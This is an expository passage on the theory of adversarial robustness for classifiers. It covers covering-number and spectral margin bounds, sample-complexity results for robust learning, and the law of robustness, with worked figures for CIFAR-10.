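Covering numbers measure this crowding for the whole class of smooth functions. For a tolerance η, the covering number N is the size of the smallest list of functions such that every function in the class is within η of some function on the list at every input. If the list is short, the class contains few substantially different functions, so it cannot fit many arbitrary labellings.

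Consider functions with values between −1 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant of at most L, on a connected region of d dimensions and diameter D. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove that, for η up to 1,

log N ≤ c × ((1 + LD)/η)^d,

where c depends only on d. They spread a net of points over the region so that every input lies within η/(8L) of one of them. This takes at most (1 + 16LD/η)^d points. They then round the function's value at each net point to a multiple of η/4. Neighbouring net points are so close that, once the rounded value at one of them is known, only five are possible at the next. Two functions with the same rounded values differ by at most η/2 everywhere, so one of them can stand for both on the list.

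The list therefore has roughly 5^N entries, where N is the number of net points. With LD = 1 and η = 0.5, N is at most 33 on a line, 33² = 1,089 in a plane and about 2 × 10³⁰ in 20 dimensions.

A standard result known as Dudley's entropy integral turns covering numbers into a bound on the Rademacher complexity, and so on the generalisation gap. For n training examples and any α between 0 and 1, the complexity is at most a constant times

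α + (1/√n) × ∫ √(log N) dη, with η running from α to 1.

Write K for c^(1/d) × (1 + LD), so that log N is at most (K/η)^d. For d of 3 or more, the integral is at most a constant times K^(d/2) × α^(1 − d/2). If we choose α = K × n^(−1/d), both terms become proportional to

(1 + LD) × n^(−1/d).

More and colleagues obtain the same rate for the squared loss under attack. The highest and lowest values that a function takes within distance ρ of x are also functions of x, with the same Lipschitz constant. The worst-case loss at x depends only on these two values, so allowing perturbations at most doubles the complexity bound.

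Halving n^(−1/d) requires 2^d times as many examples. At d = 20, this is about a million times as much data, whereas halving a bound that shrinks like 1/√n requires only four times as much. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values per picture and 50,000 training pictures, n^(−1/d) is about 0.996, so the data hardly reduce the bound. When LD is large, halving the Lipschitz constant L nearly halves the bound, which at d = 20 is almost as large a reduction as a millionfold increase in data would give. But the bound starts so high that this seldom yields a useful guarantee.

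Photographs, however, don't fill the space of possible pixel values. If a camera circles a single object under a lamp of varying brightness, two numbers describe every picture it takes, the angle and the brightness. The pictures therefore form a two-dimensional sheet inside the much larger space. The net in the proof only has to cover this sheet, so the exponent becomes the sheet's dimension, known as the intrinsic dimension. At an intrinsic dimension of 5, halving the bound takes 32 times as much data. An attacker can push a picture off the sheet, but the argument still holds because the highest and lowest nearby values are still Lipschitz functions on the sheet. How much this helps in practice depends on the intrinsic dimension of real photographs. At 20, halving the bound takes about a million times as much data.

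### Fitting noisy labels

More and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the robust gap, and this bound grows as the Lipschitz constant shrinks. It applies when the model has fitted some of the label noise.

The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and the loss is the squared difference between label and output, so the gap is a difference in loss, not accuracy. Let s² be the average variance of the label given the input. For labels of +1 and −1, s² is about 0.25 if one label in fifteen is flipped at random. No model can have an average test loss below s², with or without an attack.

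Now suppose that the training loss is s² − e, which is below the noise level by e. An attack of radius ρ can move each output by at most Lρ. It can therefore raise the root-mean-square training error from √(s² − e) to at most √(s² − e) + Lρ. The robust training loss is at most the square of that sum, and subtracting it from s² gives

robust gap ≥ e − 2Lρ√(s² − e) − L²ρ².

With s² = 0.25, e = 0.16, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.16 − 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.09. The bound rises to about 0.13 if L falls to 0.5, and approaches 0.16 as L approaches zero. At L = 2 the bound is zero, so it no longer guarantees any gap.

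The smoother model has a larger gap because, with the same amount of fitted noise, an attack raises its training loss less, while its test loss still cannot fall below s². It does not necessarily do worse on new inputs. A smaller constant also makes noise harder to fit. The covering-number bound limits the gap for every function with constant L, so with enough data no such function can have a training loss far below the noise level. In many dimensions, the amount of data needed is again enormous. The minimum constant needed to fit the noise, which follows from this bound, is related to the law of robustness, the subject of a later section.

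The bound applies only when the labels are noisy, because e cannot be positive otherwise. More and colleagues report no experiments, and they acknowledge that classifiers are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, which their proof does not cover.

### Large margins in linear classifiers

Defenders of Lipschitz control can reply that the constant should be judged together with the margin. For linear classifiers, the two together give a generalisation guarantee that does not depend on the number of dimensions.

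A linear classifier for two classes computes the score w · x and predicts from its sign. The Lipschitz constant of the score is the length of w. Dividing the absolute value of the score by this length gives the distance from x to the decision boundary, called the input margin. Let w have length 1, let every input have length at most B, and require every training input to lie on the correct side of the boundary with an input margin of at least γ. How many points can such classifiers fit under every possible labelling?

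Write the labels yᵢ as +1 or −1. Each of the n points then satisfies yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ γ, and adding these inequalities gives

nγ ≤ w · (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ) ≤ ‖y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ‖.

If we choose the labels by coin toss, the expected squared length of the sum equals the total of the squared input lengths, because the cross terms average to zero. That total is at most nB², so at least one labelling gives a sum of length at most B√n. For that labelling, nγ ≤ B√n, so n ≤ (B/γ)².

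With B = 1 and γ = 0.1, linear classifiers can fit every labelling of at most 100 points, even in a million dimensions. Without the restriction to linear functions, the same constant and margin allow any combination of the values +0.1 and −0.1 on points at least 0.2 apart. A ball of radius 1 in 20 dimensions can hold at least 5²⁰ such points, about 95 trillion. The guarantee for linear classifiers therefore depends on their linearity as well as on the constant and margin.

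### Margin bounds for networks

Networks can have more parameters than training examples and still do well on new inputs, which bounds based on counting parameters cannot explain. How well a linear classifier generalises depends on its norm and margin, not its number of parameters. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) sought a similar result for networks in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*.

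The best-known result of this kind comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. It holds with high probability for every margin γ > 0 and, leaving out logarithmic factors and a small term for the confidence level, it has the form

test error ≤ share of training inputs with margin at most γ + constant × BR/(γ√n),

if every input has length B. R is the "spectral complexity" of the network. For ReLU layers with weight matrices A₁, A₂ and so on, it is

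R = (product of the spectral norms ‖Aᵢ‖) × (sum of (bᵢ/‖Aᵢ‖)^(2/3))^(3/2).

Here bᵢ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of Aᵢ − Mᵢ, and Mᵢ is a reference matrix chosen before training. Bartlett and colleagues set Mᵢ to zero for plain networks and recommend the identity matrix for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input. When Mᵢ is zero, dividing all the scores by 100 divides both R and γ by 100 and leaves the bound unchanged. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that a bound with the margin alone would not be valid, because anyone could enlarge the margins by enlarging the weights.

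In their proof, Bartlett and colleagues count functions layer by layer, replacing each weight matrix with one from a finite list. The resulting error can grow by at most the product of the later layers' spectral norms, which is why a product of spectral norms appears in their upper bound. They also proved a lower bound, which shows that if we limit only the product of the spectral norms, the networks' capacity to fit random labels can grow in proportion to that product.

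The second factor of R can be very large even for a 1-Lipschitz network. Suppose a network has ten layers of width 1,000 with orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all 1. The product of the spectral norms is then 1. Each matrix has 1,000 rows of length 1, so with the reference at zero, each bᵢ is 1,000 and R is (10 × 1,000^(2/3))^(3/2), or about 31,600. Even if the margin γ is as large as B, the term BR/(γ√n) stays above 1 until n passes a billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 50,000 training pictures, the bound therefore gives no useful limit on the error rate.

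Neyshabur and colleagues derived a similar bound by a simpler route. They add random noise to the weights and calculate how much noise the network tolerates before its outputs change by more than a quarter of the margin. A network that tolerates a lot of noise doesn't depend on the exact values of its weights and has a better guarantee. The change in the outputs is again at most proportional to the product of the spectral norms. They acknowledge that the final version of Bartlett and colleagues' bound is strictly better than theirs. Their bound also improves on parameter counting only if a few directions dominate each weight matrix. Many 1-Lipschitz networks use orthogonal matrices, which are the opposite extreme because they stretch all directions equally.

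### Tests on trained networks

A bound that is too large to use as a guarantee could still rank networks correctly. Bartlett and colleagues tested whether their bound does this by training AlexNet on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The Lipschitz bound (the product of the spectral norms) was higher for the random labels, and it kept growing during training even after the generalisation gap had levelled off. Dividing it by the margin removed this growth. The raw margins were similar for true and random labels, but once divided by the spectral complexity, the margins were clearly smaller for the network trained on random labels.

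Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. For the main experiment, they trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values of seven settings, such as depth, width, learning rate and dropout. They stopped training when the loss reached 0.01, so nearly all the networks fitted the training set. They then compared more than 40 measures with the networks' generalisation gaps, using a rank correlation that is 1 if a measure orders every pair of networks correctly and −1 if it orders every pair wrongly.

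| Measure | Correlation over all networks | Average when one setting varies |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Inverse of the output margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 0.516 |

The spectral measure, which resembles that of Bartlett and colleagues, put about 77% of pairs of networks in the wrong order. Its correlation with the generalisation gap was negative for all seven settings and strongest for depth, at −0.908, because deeper networks had higher spectral complexity but smaller gaps. The path norm, which sums the products of weights along all routes through the network, did better. So did sharpness, which measures how easily changes to the weights raise the training error.

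These results show that the spectral measure is a poor predictor of which of two ordinary networks will generalise better. They don't disprove the theorem, because an upper bound can rise while the quantity it limits falls.

Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, controlled the margins instead of only observing them. They trained small networks on 1,000 MNIST digits with either true or random labels, using a loss that pushes every training margin towards a chosen target. They first reproduced the earlier pattern, in which the network trained on true labels had larger normalised margins. When they constrained the weights and raised the target for the random labels to 100, the network trained on random labels had the larger normalised margins. Its test accuracy was 10%, against 81% for the network trained on true labels.

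The theorem also covers random labels, so the bound for the random-label network, which had 90% test error, must be at least about 90%. The true-label network had smaller normalised margins, so its bound is even higher, although its test error was only 19%.

In a more standard training setup, however, Farhang and colleagues found that test performance closely tracked the normalised margin as they varied it. The margin evidently matters among the solutions that ordinary training finds, even though it cannot rule out unusual solutions that fit noise.

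Weight-based measures can also depend heavily on how the network was trained. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined the path norm, which had done fairly well in the study by Jiang and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-50 on training sets of different sizes from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. With one common optimiser, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With another, Adam, at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and no longer moved in one direction. Lowering Adam's learning rate tenfold brought it back above 100,000. The test error barely changed, and dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove the instability.

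Von Berg and colleagues report better results for the average margin divided by an estimate of the whole network's Lipschitz constant, a ratio that does not change when the scores are rescaled. In networks with eight hidden layers on CIFAR-10, the ratio rose with width from 256 to 2,048 units and followed test accuracy, while weight norms did not. Their theory also gives a bound that improves as the ratio grows, but the bound depends on the number of parameters too, and it requires the values of smooth functions to cluster tightly around their averages. Test accuracy in the experiments was only about 50%, and Jiang and colleagues had already warned against drawing conclusions from changes in width alone, since width could affect both the measure and the generalisation gap without any causal link between them.

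## How much data robust classifiers need

Many different classifiers can fit the same training set smoothly and with large margins, and more examples rule some of them out. Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy on new inputs. It can be far higher for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy, even when some classifier achieves both.

### Two Gaussian classes

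Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, began with an experiment in which adversarial training on CIFAR-10 produced a network that withstood attacks on nearly all its training images but had a robust test accuracy of only 47%. On MNIST, the same method reached about 90%, with a small gap between training and test robustness. To see whether a shortage of data could explain such a gap, they studied a problem simple enough to solve exactly.

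Each input is a list of d numbers. Inputs labelled +1 scatter around a centre θ, and inputs labelled −1 scatter around −θ. The centre θ has length √d, so its coordinates typically have magnitude about 1. Each coordinate of an input has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, which may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). When d is large, the noise in a coordinate can therefore be much larger than the signal.

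Suppose d is 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. A learner sees one example w, labelled +1, and classifies each new input x by the sign of w · x. For new inputs labelled +1, w · x averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, because the noise largely cancels over so many coordinates. The classifier is therefore wrong far less than 1% of the time.

An attacker who can shift every coordinate by ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. These values are mostly noise and sum to about 40,700. With ε = 0.25, the attacker can lower the score by about 10,200, enough to flip roughly half the answers. The noise that cancelled for ordinary inputs now adds up because the attacker chooses the direction of every shift.

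Averaging 100 examples cuts the noise in w to 0.5 per coordinate. The sum of absolute values falls to about 10,100, so the same attack removes only about 2,500 from the average score, which is still 10,000. The classifier withstands the attack on almost every input.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for attacks of any size up to ε = 1/4, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. With fewer than another constant times ε²√d/log d examples, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is almost as bad as guessing. One example is enough for 99% clean accuracy in every case.

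In the proof of the lower bound, the coordinates of θ are drawn at random. Given the examples, a new input labelled +1 follows a bell curve centred at some estimate z, and an input labelled −1 follows the same curve centred at −z. If no coordinate of z exceeds ε in magnitude, the attacker can subtract z from inputs labelled +1 and add it to those labelled −1. Both then follow the same curve around zero, so no classifier can tell them apart. The attacker can do this without knowing which classifier is in use.

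The bound's constants matter for inputs of realistic size. With σ = d^(1/4)/2 and ε = 0.25, this argument rules out learning from a single example only once d reaches a few million, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The number of examples required also grows fairly slowly, increasing about tenfold when the number of coordinates increases a hundredfold.

The amount of extra data robustness requires also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1 and agrees with its class centre slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, and it can be both accurate and robust after training on one example. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly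 reduced the data that networks needed to classify them robustly. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

Schmidt and colleagues also ran adversarial training on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. SVHN, with more than 600,000 training images, was large enough to show clean accuracy levelling off well before robust accuracy did.

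### A rule that the learner must memorise

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a much larger gap than one that grows like √d. For any number of training examples n, its "No Free Robustness" theorem describes a family of two-class problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and perfect clean accuracy is easy to learn, yet every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

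For n = 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the construction uses 23 features. Each of the first 22 is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so their values correspond to one of the 2²² (about 4.2 million) corners of a hypercube. A rule φ assigns a label of +1 or −1 to every corner, and the family contains one problem for every possible rule. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

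The sign of the last feature always gives the label, so it is enough for perfect clean accuracy. For every rule, there is also a robust classifier that rounds the first 22 features to +1 or −1, which undoes any perturbation shorter than 1, and then looks up φ. Corners with different labels lie at least 2 apart, so the classes are r-separated with r = 1. The distance construction of Yang and colleagues therefore also gives a robust classifier with a small Lipschitz constant.

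No algorithm can learn it, because an attacker can set the last feature to zero, a change of only δ, and leave the classifier to predict the label from the corner alone. The classifier can look up the label if the corner was in the training set. Otherwise, when all rules are equally likely, the label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, whatever the labels of the other corners. The 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the corners, so robust accuracy is at most 1.2% plus half of the other 98.8%, or 50.6%.

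Each additional large feature doubles the number of corners and therefore the data required. Yang and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists when the classes are separated, but the available data may not be enough to learn it.

The theorem averages over all rules, and almost all of them are as patternless as coin tosses. A learner that knew the label depended on only three of the large features, for instance, would need far fewer examples. The rule that determines whether a picture shows a cat is surely not arbitrary, so the theorem shows that the difficulty can arise, but not that it arises for photographs.

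### The nearest-neighbour upper bound

Exponentially many examples are also enough, under mild conditions. Prach and Lampert assume that all features lie between 0 and 1 and that some classifier is right under every ℓ∞ perturbation of size up to δ, where δ now stands for the attack radius. A learner can then reach an average robust accuracy of 99% at radius δ/2 with

n ≥ 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d

examples, where the brackets mean rounding up. It only has to give each input the label of its nearest training example.

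Inputs of different classes must be at least 2δ apart, or the assumed classifier could not be correct everywhere within δ of both. Suppose a test input lies within δ of a training example. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation smaller than δ/2 leaves the input less than 3δ/2 from that example and more than 3δ/2 from every example of another class. The nearest example therefore still has the correct label.

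We still need to show that almost every test input has such a neighbour. We divide the space into ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes with sides of length at most δ, so a test input is close enough to any training example in the same box. If an input falls in a given box with probability p, that box contains none of the n training examples with probability at most e^(−np). The probability that a test input falls in that box and the box has no training example is therefore at most p × e^(−np), which is never more than 1/(en). Summed over all the boxes, the chance of failure is at most ⌈1/δ⌉^d/(en), which is just under 1% for the stated n.

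For CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues measured between classes is 0.106, so the bound requires 37 × 10³⁰⁷² images. But Prach and Lampert estimated an intrinsic dimension of only about 28, based on how distances between nearest neighbours shrink as the dataset grows. Even at that dimension, reducing the Euclidean distance between nearest neighbours to about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images, or 2 × 10²⁶ times the current training set. This figure extrapolates far beyond the existing data and applies to the nearest-neighbour method, whereas trained networks already do much better with 50,000 images.

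### Guarantees for every distribution

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved that robustness need not raise the worst-case sample complexity, which seems at first to contradict the findings above.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's results concern a fixed family of classifiers and its VC dimension V, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If some member of the family is perfectly robust, a learner can reach a robust error of at most t with a number of examples proportional to V/t, plus a term for the confidence level. Ordinary learning has the same requirement in the worst case. They also proved a matching result for families without a perfectly robust member.

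The hypercube example is consistent with this guarantee. A family that contains the robust classifier for every rule can label all 2²² corners in every way, so V is at least 2²², or about 4.2 million, and the guarantee requires millions of examples. Clean accuracy needs only a family with one member, the sign of the last feature. Robustness requires more data here because it needs a much richer family. In the Gaussian example, linear classifiers have a VC dimension of about d, far more than either one example or √d, so the worst-case guarantee is too coarse to reflect the difference that Schmidt and colleagues found.

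The choice of algorithm also matters. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had shown earlier that minimising robust error on the training set, as adversarial training tries to do, can fail however much data there is, even with V = 1. Both 2026 papers avoid this problem by training many classifiers on random parts of the data and taking a majority vote. Any one classifier may be wrong at some perturbation of a new input, but the attacker needs a single perturbation that fools half of them.

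Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof trains a separate classifier on each subset of the examples, so that each classifier is robustly correct on its own subset. For each example, the classifiers trained without it take a majority vote. Let q be the number of examples for which this vote is wrong at some perturbation. For each of these q examples, half of all subsets omit it, and at least half of the classifiers trained on those subsets are wrong at that perturbation, so at least a quarter of all the classifiers are wrong there. The average classifier is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the q perturbations, which implies that at least 1/16 of the classifiers are wrong at q/5 or more.

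A classifier can be wrong only about examples missing from its subset. At most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of the subsets can therefore produce any particular pattern of q/5 or more errors, so the classifiers must produce at least 2^(q/5)/16 different patterns. A family of VC dimension V can produce at most about (2.72 × q/V)^V patterns on q inputs. These two bounds are compatible only if q is at most 60V. With m examples, the share of failures is then at most 60V/m, however many perturbations the attacker can choose from.

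*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states that adversarial learning can often need arbitrarily more samples than ordinary learning. This applies to learners that minimise the robust error on the training set, and learners that predict by a vote among classifiers can avoid it. The same work gives an example in which learning to withstand most perturbations, rather than all of them, takes no more data than ordinary learning.

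These guarantees offer little direct help with image classifiers. Large networks usually have a VC dimension well above the number of training images, so the bound puts no useful limit on their error. Montasser also proved that, for some families, a learner that uses robust training as a black box needs 2^(V+1) − 1 training runs, however many examples it has. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting among adversarially trained networks would improve robust accuracy in practice.

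### Training on parts of CIFAR-10

Experiments are needed to tell whether photographs resemble the hypercube. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured certified robust accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, about 0.14. They made proportionally more passes through smaller subsets, so every network received the same amount of computation.

Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy, which reached about 62% with all 50,000 pictures. More computation on the same data also helped, but much less, and the gains levelled off. After long training, a convolutional network and a plain fully connected one performed almost equally well, although convolutions help a great deal in ordinary image classification.

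The gain of 5 points per doubling can't continue indefinitely. Prach and Lampert repeated the experiment on MNIST, where accuracy was already close to 100% and the curve flattened. They also tried CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, where the curve began almost flat near chance level. Even if the rate held, going from 62% to 92% on CIFAR-10 would take six more doublings, for a total of 3.2 million images.

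They suggest two tentative reasons for the steady gain. If the answer for a test picture depends on its few nearest training pictures, the chance that the nth training picture is among them is proportional to 1/n. The sum of these chances grows as the logarithm of n, so it rises by the same amount each time the training set doubles. Alternatively, accuracy may depend on the distance to the nearest training picture. With an intrinsic dimension of 28, each doubling shortens that distance by about 2.4%.

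### Directions with little variance

Prach and Lampert also looked for counterparts of the hypercube's tiny feature in CIFAR-10. They used the dataset's 3,072 principal components, which are perpendicular directions in the space of pixel values, ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. They kept only some of these components, turned the result back into pictures, and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on those pictures. The figures below are percentages.

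| Components kept | Share of variance | Clean test accuracy, ordinary network | Certified test accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 62 |

Components 513 to 3,072 contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network classified 85% of test pictures correctly from them alone. The 1-Lipschitz network did no better than chance, since small perturbations can erase differences of this size. The ordinary network still reached 39% clean accuracy from the last 1,024 components, which contain 0.02% of the variance.

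Combining components 1–16 with 513–3,072 comes closest to the hypercube. The large directions are easy to memorise but are of little use for classifying new pictures. Without data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the training pictures), a 1-Lipschitz network reached 97% certified accuracy on the training set from the first 16 components alone. The small directions generalise well but are too weak to be robust.

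The full dataset fits the comparison less well. Removing the components after the first 512 lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by only 3 points and the robust one's by only 1. CIFAR-10 therefore has plenty of usable information outside its weakest directions, and most of it must lie in components 17 to 512. In the hypercube, by contrast, a learner without the tiny feature has to guess. The test still shows that a robust classifier must ignore signals that an ordinary one can use, which makes its task harder and may explain why it needs more data.

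### Robust fitting without robust generalisation

1-Lipschitz networks evidently have enough capacity to fit the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures robustly, which counts against limited capacity as a rival explanation. Prach and Lampert trained two such networks for 3,000 passes without data augmentation, using a loss that penalises small margins, and both fitted the training set robustly. The fully connected one had almost perfect certified training accuracy even at a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius. Certified accuracy on test pictures was much lower at every radius. Prach and Lampert caution that the networks might not have enough capacity for a much larger training set.

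Another possibility is that these architectures generalise badly whatever their task. To examine this, they trained one architecture using a loss with an adjustable setting. No value of the setting gave both high clean accuracy and high certified accuracy. One value gave 93.2% clean and 0% certified accuracy, and another gave 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy.

The first result is close to the ordinary network's 94%, so the architecture does not prevent good clean accuracy. We can't tell from this experiment whether the shortfall in robust accuracy comes from too little data or an unsuitable loss, since a different loss might have done better on the same images. The scaling curves are better evidence that too little data is the cause, although they come from small images and Euclidean perturbations of a single radius.

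### Larger datasets and larger models

Data played a smaller role in a broader comparison. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the attack. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a rate 3.2 points lower, or about one point per doubling, while a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rate 13.4 points lower.

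DINOv2-G was the most robust model, with an attack success rate of 10.3%. It was trained on a carefully selected set of images. The SigLIP models were nearly as robust but used about 155 times as much data. Most CLIP models, which are trained on images and captions collected from the web, were less robust than the size of their training sets would predict. Zimmerli and colleagues concluded that selecting good data matters more than collecting more of it.

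These results are compatible with those of Prach and Lampert, because the attacks were so different. The attacks here included visible masks, drawings and blurred pictures, with no limit on the size of the change and no search guided by the model's gradients. The models also differed in many ways at once, and those trained on more data tended to be larger (a correlation of 0.59), so the separate effects of data and size are uncertain.

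Prach and Lampert saw signs that the amount of training data and the size of the network have to grow together. When they trained on up to a million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10, certified accuracy continued to rise beyond what the original images allowed. The gains eventually shrank for 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size, perhaps partly because generated images are lower in quality.

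## How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Solving n equations usually takes n unknowns, so a network with about n parameters should be able to fit n training labels. Most networks have many more. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proposed a partial explanation. About n parameters are enough to fit noisy labels, but a slowly changing function that fits them needs about nd parameters, where d is the number of values in each input.

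### The law of robustness

The setting and symbols are the same as in the earlier argument about fitting noise. A model with p parameters has an average squared error of s² − e on its n training examples, where s² is the noise level. With high probability over the choice of examples, its Lipschitz constant L then satisfies

L ≥ constant × (e/s) × √(nd/p),

leaving out logarithmic factors. With p = n, L must be of order √d. For L to stay of order 1, p must be of order nd. The bound holds for every setting of the parameters at once, so a better training method cannot get round it.

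The theorem requires noisy labels because a small model can sometimes fit clean ones smoothly. For example, if two classes are linearly separable with a wide margin, a linear function with d + 1 parameters is enough.

It also requires parameters of limited size, and small changes to them must change the outputs only slightly. Otherwise one parameter could replace any number of them, because we could list all the smooth functions to some precision and use the parameter to give a position in the list. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network that works similarly, with one adjustable parameter. It fits at least three quarters of up to 2^d/100 random labels, but the parameter can be as large as 2^(2^d).

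The last assumption is isoperimetry, which means that the values of any smooth function cluster tightly around their average. For a function f with Lipschitz constant L and any t,

probability that |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t is at most 2 × exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c depends on the distribution of the inputs. On a sphere of radius 1, c is of order 1. Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator, so a slowly changing function cannot take very different values on two large parts of it. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions, provided there are not too many of them for the number of examples.

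### Why a small model must be steep

The proof is easiest to follow when each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the model must fit the labels exactly. Any one function chosen before the data are seen has an average output at least 1 away from one of the two labels, say +1. By isoperimetry, the function equals +1 at a random input with probability at most 2 × exp(−d/(2cL²)). For d = 3,072, c = 1 and L = 10, this is less than one in two million.

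About half the labels are +1, and the function has to match all of them. The probability of this is at most about exp(−nd/(4cL²)), if we ignore the factor of 2. With N functions to try, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most N times as large. Success is therefore unlikely unless log N is at least nd/(4cL²), which means

L ≥ √(nd/(4c × log N)).

A network has infinitely many parameter settings, but rounding each of its p parameters to one of m values leaves only m^p settings and barely changes the outputs. With N = m^p, log N is p × log m, and the law follows.

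The same argument gives a generalisation bound. For functions with p parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most L, the Rademacher complexity is at most a constant times the larger of L√(p/(nd)) and 1/√n, again ignoring logarithms. When p is well below nd, this is far better than the earlier covering-number bound, which hardly shrinks as data are added. But with L = 1 and p = nd, which is enough parameters to make a smooth fit to noise possible, the first term reaches 1 and the bound no longer guarantees that a smooth fit will generalise.

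Bubeck and Sellke showed that the law is close to the best possible for points spread evenly over a sphere. Such points almost always lie at least 1 apart, unless there are exponentially many of them, so a function can have a separate bump at each training input, with the label as its height. Storing the inputs and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, and the function's Lipschitz constant is of order 1. A smaller model can first project every input onto p/n dimensions. This shrinks the distances between inputs by a factor of about √(nd/p), so the bumps must be steeper by the same factor. Like the distance construction of Yang and colleagues, these functions memorise the training set.

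Compressing a large network does not avoid the law. If only q of its p parameters are non-zero, q takes the place of p in the bound, apart from a logarithmic factor. The general bound for a network with D layers, √(nd/(Dp)), decreases with depth, but this advantage almost disappears if the product of the layers' spectral norms stays moderate, as it does in 1-Lipschitz networks.

The factor d comes from isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a bound of order √(n/p) for any distribution on a bounded region. They also proved that any function that fits n noisy labels, however many parameters it has, has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d). More and colleagues obtained the same order for the loss under attack. The n^(1/d) bound reflects the crowding described earlier, which hardly matters for CIFAR-10, where n^(1/d) is about 1.004.

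### The numbers for CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The table shows √(nd/p) for networks of several sizes. The last column uses the intrinsic dimension of 28 that Prach and Lampert estimated.

| Parameters p | √(nd/p) with d = 3,072 | √(nd/p) with d = 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 5.3 |
| 1 million | 12 | 1.2 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.37 |
| 154 million | 1.0 | 0.10 |

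A smooth fit takes about 154 million parameters if we count all 3,072 dimensions, and 1.4 million if we count only 28. Many ordinary networks exceed the smaller figure. The right figure may lie between the two, since Bubeck and Sellke point out that data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. For example, a sphere of radius 0.5 behaves as if it had four times its actual dimension.

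The minimum constant also depends on the units of the inputs. The table is for inputs with a length of about 1, and making them longer by some factor divides the constant by that factor. If pixel values typically lie 0.25 from their averages, a CIFAR-10 picture lies about 14 from the average picture, and the 55 in the table becomes about 4.

The table also leaves out the constant in the theorem. One version of the proof has an explicit constant, which reduces the bound to at most (e/100) × √(nd/p) when c = 1. With e = 0.16 and 50,000 parameters, the bound is 0.09, and a function with a Lipschitz constant that small could not fit labels of +1 and −1 on inputs of length 1 anyway. Constants in such proofs are usually far from the best possible, so the formula is more useful for its scaling than for its exact values.

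Bubeck and Sellke made similar estimates for two other datasets and called them highly speculative. For MNIST, they assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier adversarial training experiments, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The estimate agrees only roughly with these results, and the law concerns training error and Euclidean distance, while the experiments measured robust test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

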